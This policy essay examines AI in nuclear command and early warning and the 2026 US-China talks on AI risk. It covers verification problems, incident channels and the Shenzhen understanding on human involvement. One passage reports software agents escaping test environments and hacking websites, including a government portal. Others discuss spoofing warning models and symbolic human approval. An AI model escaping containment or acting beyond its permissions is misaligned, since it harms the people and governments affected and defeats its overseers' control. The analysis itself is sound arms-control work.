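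Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association worries that commanders under pressure will receive AI-generated options that leave out creative, human-centered alternatives. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he also notes that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. By Lin's criteria, AI is better suited to planning a cruise missile's route than to recommending what a commander should do, and safer for selecting targets in advance than during a crisis.

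Planners could get some of Ford's benefit by using AI in peacetime to prepare more options, then reviewing each one themselves. The president would have more choices in a crisis, and nobody would have to trust a plan that software had produced minutes earlier. This would not help with a request the planners had not foreseen.

Ford's exception for the launch decision concerns "damage limitation", the effort to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible once a full-scale nuclear war has begun. He argues that finding and hitting targets then becomes mostly a mechanical problem in which speed matters most, and that there may be some logic in full automation. He acknowledges that this would hardly be consistent with the Lima statement. The exception would also depend on a person or program correctly judging that an all-out war had begun.

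### When approval becomes a formality

Sun warned that a human who is nominally in or on the loop can be limited to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". Ford cites press reports that an operator using Project Maven, an American program that identifies targets, could approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That would leave an average of 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Ford says he can't judge from outside whether operators are rubber-stamping the software's choices or have become better at their work.

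Sun wanted governments to show that human control is genuine, and suggested that they log errors and report when a system's decisions differ sharply from what people expected. A military could also test its officers by planting 20 false warnings among 1,000 training alerts. If the officers approved all 1,000, their approval would be no safeguard against false warnings. The test would help the military's own commanders, but a rival could not verify the results.

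### China's early-warning debate

Chinese specialists disagree about how useful AI would be in early warning. According to China Brief, some expect commanders in a crisis to face more data than they can handle. They argue that AI could screen the data, separate false warnings from real ones and give leaders more time, and some expect it to propose responses. Others point out that little good training data exists for nuclear matters. An enemy who knows how a model weighs information could mislead it by revealing some things and hiding others. Chinese experts also worry that faked recordings of leaders could fool intelligence analysts.

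Most of the articles behind this account date from 2021, and none is an official plan. China Brief acknowledges that such analysis has limited predictive power because China discloses so little. It argues that a move toward launch on warning would give Beijing a stronger incentive to use AI to process warning data. Whether China is making that move is disputed.

The causation could also run the other way, with faster software making launch on warning possible. In a hypothetical example, incoming missiles take 25 minutes to land. Chinese staff need 10 minutes to assess the warning, 6 to prepare options, and 12 to send an order and launch. That adds up to 28 minutes, so China cannot fire before the missiles land and its leader has no reason to hurry. If AI cuts the first two steps to 3 and 2 minutes, the total falls to 17. The leader would then have 8 minutes to decide whether to launch or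 wait, which creates a new risk of firing on a false alarm.

A country that could already launch on warning could use the same 11 extra minutes to check the warning. AI in early warning could therefore make one country safer and another more dangerous, depending on what each country's forces could do before adopting it.

China Brief reports that Chinese analysts see AI in the US nuclear command system as a threat to China's ability to retaliate, and expect China to respond by making its nuclear forces more mobile and better able to penetrate defenses. In Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, writes that a weaker nuclear power unsure whether its weapons would survive could face a "use it or lose it" dilemma. He thinks rules about who controls the launch button cannot solve this, because AI is used at many points in a large system of people and machines.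 He also wants mutual no-first-use pledges.

### American plans and law

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-made", but that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Shanahan, who quotes Cotton, nonetheless saw no evidence of plans to put AI directly into nuclear command systems. Both can be true if Cotton meant analysis and planning outside the formal system, but the boundary of that system is unclear. Shanahan counts more than 100 nuclear command systems in the US Air Force alone, along with many ordinary networks that feed into the wider nuclear enterprise.

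The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking the sensors and commanders of all its services depends on AI to organize and analyze incoming data. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), by Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab. The strategy shows where AI could enter nuclear command, but it does not establish that AI already assesses nuclear warnings. Kimball went further in September 2026, writing that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to integrate AI into nuclear command, but his short editorial does not identify a specific system.

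Congress has done little to settle which uses are acceptable beyond the general declaration in its fiscal 2025 defense act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an American research group, the fiscal 2026 act created a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI and required a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses. Those provisions apply to the whole department, not specifically to nuclear command.

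A Senate bill in the 2025–2026 Congress, S.4784, would ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. This would put into US law roughly what Biden affirmed in Lima, making it harder for a later president to abandon. The ban would still allow AI to assess warnings and draft options.

### Why inspectors could not check

Kahl thinks verifiable agreements on military AI may be hard to devise because of what he calls a "double-distinguishability problem". AI software with military uses, such as a hacking tool, can be present in both civilian and military networks. Within a military, a satellite or drone that uses AI is extremely hard to tell apart from one that does not.

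Earlier arms control agreements were easier to verify than limits on AI would be. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet-designed missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Both governments could trust that measurement because experts could check it against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI, because methods for working out what a neural network is doing are still too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

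An inspector checking an American warning station would therefore need to see the code actually running on its computers. The Americans could disguise that code, as Lin warned, or replace it after the inspector left. If the inspection worked, a Chinese inspector might learn how the software distinguishes missiles from harmless objects, and so how to fool it. Kahl notes that fear of exposing vulnerabilities can keep governments out of an agreement.

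### Promises worth making without inspection

A promise that nobody can check is still useful if each country has its own reasons to keep it, or if cheating by the other side would do little harm. The Lima statement meets both conditions, because leaders rarely want to give up their power and a rival gains little by automating its launch decision. Kahl looked for more measures like this, which he called "no-regrets" steps.

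His best candidate is a promise that neither side will use AI to imitate or manipulate official communications, backed by agreed ways to verify text and voice messages. If a caller who sounded like China's defense minister said a missile launch was an accident, American officers could ask for an agreed code. The code would protect them even if Beijing broke the promise or a third country made the call.

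Qi proposed a narrow communication channel for moments when an AI system seems to have malfunctioned or come under attack. The two sides would use it to establish whether the problem was "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", not to argue about blame. They would exchange a few facts, such as when the problem happened, which sector it affected, and how confident they were about its cause. Either government could lie, but the other would not have to act on what it heard. The main drawback is that an honest report would reveal a weakness.

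Kahl also suggested that the militaries exchange their principles for testing AI and descriptions of how they put it into weapons and command systems, but not the code. Each military would choose what to show, so the documents would be poor evidence of what it had deployed. They could still help one side avoid a mistake that the other had already found.

Countries can adopt some limits without an agreement. Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, contributes to an assessment behind nuclear options. A president could then ask what the model had produced and how analysts had checked it. Kimball recommends automatic "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, along with regular reports and independent audits. A country's own auditors could examine secret code without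 showing it to a rival. This would make the country's system safer, but the rival would have to trust the auditors' findings.

Kahl's pledge against AI interference would be less effective without verification, because cheating could deprive the victim of warning or the ability to retaliate. Neither military could relax its defenses because of the pledge alone, and a victim that found hostile code might be unable to prove that AI was involved. The pledge could still give officials in each government a reason to question an operation before it began. It would be more useful if the two sides first agreed on what counts as interference and could use Qi's channel when something went wrong.

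## 2026: what the official talks took up and left out

The two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years after their meeting in Geneva in May 2024. China mentioned AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the presidents did not discuss it in depth. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They began with the risk of criminals or terrorists getting hold of powerful AI models, which the unofficial teams had treated as a secondary danger. If the American account is right, they took up military decisions only at the third meeting.

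### Beijing in May

After Trump's visit of May 13–15, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", according to the aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but China did not confirm this.

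The Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the renewed interest to April 7, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could strengthen their defenses. None of them was Chinese, and the company's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

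Bessent's aim overlaps with the Carnegie–SIIS teams' worry about third parties. A criminal group with a model like Mythos might break into a power company without knowing that the company supplies a command post. But keeping such models from criminals would not limit how either military used its own models.

### Washington in September

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the White House on September 24, Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control (The New Indian Express, *Trump hails 'great friendship'*, 2026). The White House then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue is due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid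 AI tensions*, 2026).

The two governments differed over what to call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence". Beijing welcomed the dialogue, but The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) attributed the new name to the American side. In Chinese state media's account of the November meeting, Xi still used the term "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term does not exclude the simple software on a drone, although an official who wanted to keep weapons off the agenda could read it as doing so.

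Neither the channel nor the dialogue limited either country's forces. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### Shenzhen in November

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices at their next meeting for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

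The presidents met for about an hour on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue, so the exchange due by November may have been that meeting. The presidents also had Iran, American farm exports and Taiwan to discuss.

Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He did not mention the armed forces in that sentence. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported that Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Back in Washington a day later, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts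 meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. His two statements are compatible if he objects to global rules but not to rules made by the two leading powers.

Bessent went further the same day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him as telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". This would be the first time the two leaders had agreed on a limit covering conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones.

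The evidence for Bessent's claim is much weaker than for the Lima statement, which both governments published in nearly identical words on the day of that meeting. Bessent had traveled with Trump, but he was speaking on television about a trip he wanted to present as a success. Xi's sentence is consistent with the claim but too general to confirm it. Nine days after Trump and Xi met, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

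### What the Shenzhen understanding would cover

Bessent's two phrases lead to different rules. When a destroyer's defensive gun fires automatically at an incoming missile, that is a military decision, so a rule covering "any military decisions" would require a person to be involved. Shooting down one missile is hardly a "major military action", so a rule covering only those actions would not apply to the gun. Later in the interview, Bessent gave only the narrower version, that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved.

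That version would not cover the kind of incident that Kahl's pledge on routine encounters was meant to prevent. If an uncrewed American boat fired on a Chinese patrol ship by mistake, the shot could start a crisis without being a major operation. The rule could also stop applying once an operation was under way, so a general could order a campaign and then let software choose the targets. The United States could therefore accept the rule without changing its targeting doctrine, which does not rule out fully autonomous systems.

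"Involved" is also weaker than the Lima wording, "human control". An officer who watches a system and can stop it is involved, but a government might also describe an officer who only received a report as involved.

Launching nuclear weapons is a major military action, so Bessent's rule would include it. But he did not refer to the Lima statement in the remarks Reuters reported, and Trump and Xi did not repeat it in the most obvious place, the joint declaration they issued with President Vladimir Putin on the day they met. In the text published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and that countries must never fight one, and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI or human control of nuclear decisions.

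Sun Chenghao had recommended in May that the two countries extend the Lima principle to other nuclear powers, including Russia. Russia's agreement would have added the most, because Britain and France had already promised more than the principle requires in 2022. The declaration left the principle out, perhaps because Russia objected or perhaps because nobody proposed it. The declaration has only four short points, and the omission does not cancel the principle.

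The planned three-way dialogue could still take up a promise about who decides to launch nuclear weapons. China dislikes three-way nuclear negotiations, and Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) described them as neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. That objection applies to limits on warheads, but it has less force against a promise about launch decisions, which constrains a small nuclear power no more than a large one.

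The table sets the main expert proposals beside what the governments announced in 2026.

| Proposal | Who supported or made it | Official result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Both Brookings–Tsinghua teams | Bessent's rule would include it, in weaker terms; the three-way declaration omits it |
| Humans stay involved when AI assesses warnings or drafts strike options | Sun, as an individual | No joint commitment announced |
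| No intrusion into or interference with nuclear command systems | Examined by the Carnegie–SIIS teams, with most Americans opposed; Kahl proposed a version limited to AI | No commitment announced; the nuclear-risk dialogue could discuss it |
| Rules for autonomous craft near rival forces | Horowitz and Scharre, outside the talks; Kahl, as an individual | No specific rule; Bessent's broader phrase might cover a boat's decision to fire |
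| A channel for AI incidents | Qi, as an individual; IAPS, outside the talks | Agreed in September; details unsettled on November 19 |

### The case for a narrow agenda

In July, when the governments had agreed to talk but had not settled on topics, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a few risks. These included AI that helps hackers, AI that helps people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. Their proposal would keep export controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

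MacCarthy and Schonander also rejected negotiations in which each side gives something up. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, more modestly, American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects that included "autonomous military escalation". MacCarthy and Schonander thought both men were asking for too much too soon, and that red lines might follow once the two countries had rebuilt some trust.

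They took the Lima statement as the model for any understanding that did emerge. In their view, each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and neither made its policy depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and where to announce the shared position.

Parallel statements of good practice work for promises that each country would keep alone, but several of the military proposals depend on what the other side does. The United States is unlikely to decide on its own to stop spying on China's nuclear command system. Two navies that want their uncrewed boats to turn away at a predictable distance also have to agree on the distance. If each navy only issued its own statement, one might choose 1 km and the other 5 km, and a captain would still misread the other side's boat.

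R Street, a Washington think tank that favors limited government, worried that even modest talks could drift into binding limits. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China*, published a week before the May summit, recommended talking without signing anything and cited two treaties in support. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of five powers, and by the time Japan withdrew in 1934, the others had spent years planning their fleets around those limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly built a huge weapons program while other members complied.

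The second example is more relevant to AI than the first. Japan left openly, and its rivals could count battleships, so difficulty checking compliance did not cause that treaty to fail. Soviet cheating depended on secrecy, as cheating on limits to military software would. Even so, cheating would matter much less for a promise about nuclear launch than for a ban on drones.

R Street supported discussing military AI and hoped the talks could set up ways to manage crises and "build toward consensus about AI-enabled military systems". Its advice would allow almost everything in the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it, because neither side signed anything.

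### The case for including military AI

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS argued nearly the opposite, calling military AI the most tractable AI issue between the two countries because both want to avoid unintended escalation. They considered other subjects harder because Beijing's use of AI against dissidents and mistrust left over from COVID-19 complicate talks on misuse, companies from the two countries compete for the same markets, and the two political systems lead to different ideas about how to handle social disruption.

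They wanted Trump to start by reaffirming human control of nuclear weapons, then have experts work out what that means in practice. The talks would also cover conventional weapons, and the two militaries would develop the details. They answered critics who think diplomacy accommodates Beijing by saying it is also a way to warn a rival how the United States would respond to particular acts.

A shared interest in avoiding war has not been enough to get the Chinese military to discuss the risks of military AI, which it has twice refused to do, according to Gregory Allen. Stokes and Remler also note that American forces have used AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, while China's military AI is untested. They see this as a strength for Washington, but it could lead Chinese generals to put off talks until their own systems catch up.

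The November meeting partly supports both views. If Bessent is right, the presidents accepted a principle on military AI within six months of agreeing to talk, sooner than MacCarthy and Schonander thought realistic for red lines. But the presidents did so without the expert work that Stokes and Remler wanted, which may be why neither government could explain what the principle meant.

### What Chinese experts wanted

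Chinese experts writing around the time of the May summit also disagreed about how much to cover, though several included nuclear command. Sun would start with the Lima statement, bring in other nuclear powers, and have the two governments add detailed ways to assess and control the risks. This order has a practical advantage because Chinese officials would be developing a sentence Xi has already approved, while on drones they would have to win over the military from the beginning.

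Qian Xiao called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred narrow areas where both countries clearly share a risk. Her examples included joint or parallel scenario exercises, talks on terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had already held such exercises and terminology talks unofficially.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai listed "AI-related red lines in nuclear command" among high-risk subjects, along with cyberattacks and the loss of control over autonomous systems. She set two conditions that could cause trouble with Washington. China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined, and countries outside the small group of technological powers must have a part in governing AI. Trump, by contrast, described his guardrails as a matter for "the two of us".

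Some in China also suspect the talks help the United States compete. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage. On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety that week. Talks on AI safety and disputes over chip controls can therefore proceed at the same time, as MacCarthy and Schonander hoped, but they are harder to keep fully separate when the same officials handle both.

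Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* explains that Bessent had set up the dialogue with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. R Street objected that the Treasury had "no business" setting technical norms for AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that China would again send political officials to meet American technical experts, a mismatch they blamed for the poor results in Geneva. The choice of leaders also poses a problem for the military proposals, because a Treasury secretary and a vice premier who handles trade do not run naval patrols or warning centers. Defense officials would have to join before the two governments could turn a principle on military AI into orders.

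### An alert is different from a question

Experts who disagreed about the rest of the agenda mostly supported some way to communicate about incidents. R Street praised the Cold War hotline, and MacCarthy and Schonander suggested that the two sides contact each other about urgent developments between meetings. But what the governments announced in September serves a different purpose from the channel Qi Haotian proposed.

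Bessent described theirs as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The country that knows what happened would contact the other. If a software agent from an American laboratory escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese government website, Washington could tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, which laboratory was responsible and when it had shut the agent down. This is a realistic case, because OpenAI's agents hacked into several sites in 2026, including an Australian government portal.

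Qi's channel is for the country that sees something wrong and doesn't know why. If a Chinese relay carrying early-warning data went silent during a standoff over Taiwan, the United States might have nothing to report because it had done nothing, so it would not use the alert channel. Chinese officials would need to ask, using Qi's questions to determine whether the relay had actually failed, whether only that station was affected, whether it was working badly rather than not at all, whether someone was feeding it false signals, and whether other systems were starting to fail too.

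An American denial would be weak evidence, because an attacker would also deny responsibility. Facts that China could check would be more useful. For example, if American operators reported that a commercial network had failed at the same minute, Chinese technicians could compare the report with their own logs.

In an invented example, Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that the United States caused the failure. An innocent United States could supply a matching record 60% of the time, while a guilty one could fake a convincing record 10% of the time. If a record arrives, the chance that the United States was responsible falls to about 14%. If none arrives, it rises to about 69%. A channel can therefore increase suspicion of an innocent country that has no record to share, and both governments would need to expect some honest answers of "we don't know".

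The announced channel could grow to include such questions. As of November 19, the governments had not yet settled its details, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a report in Brazil's Veja. They would have to decide what counts as a serious incident, whether that includes military systems, and who answers overnight. Limiting the channel to civilian incidents would be easier because neither military would have to reveal a fault. But a warning officer would then still depend on the defense hotline, which has no agreed questions about AI.

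Xi seemed open to something broader when he met Trump and Putin. Speaking about relations between major powers in general, he called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises and warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into major conflict, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. He and Trump were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
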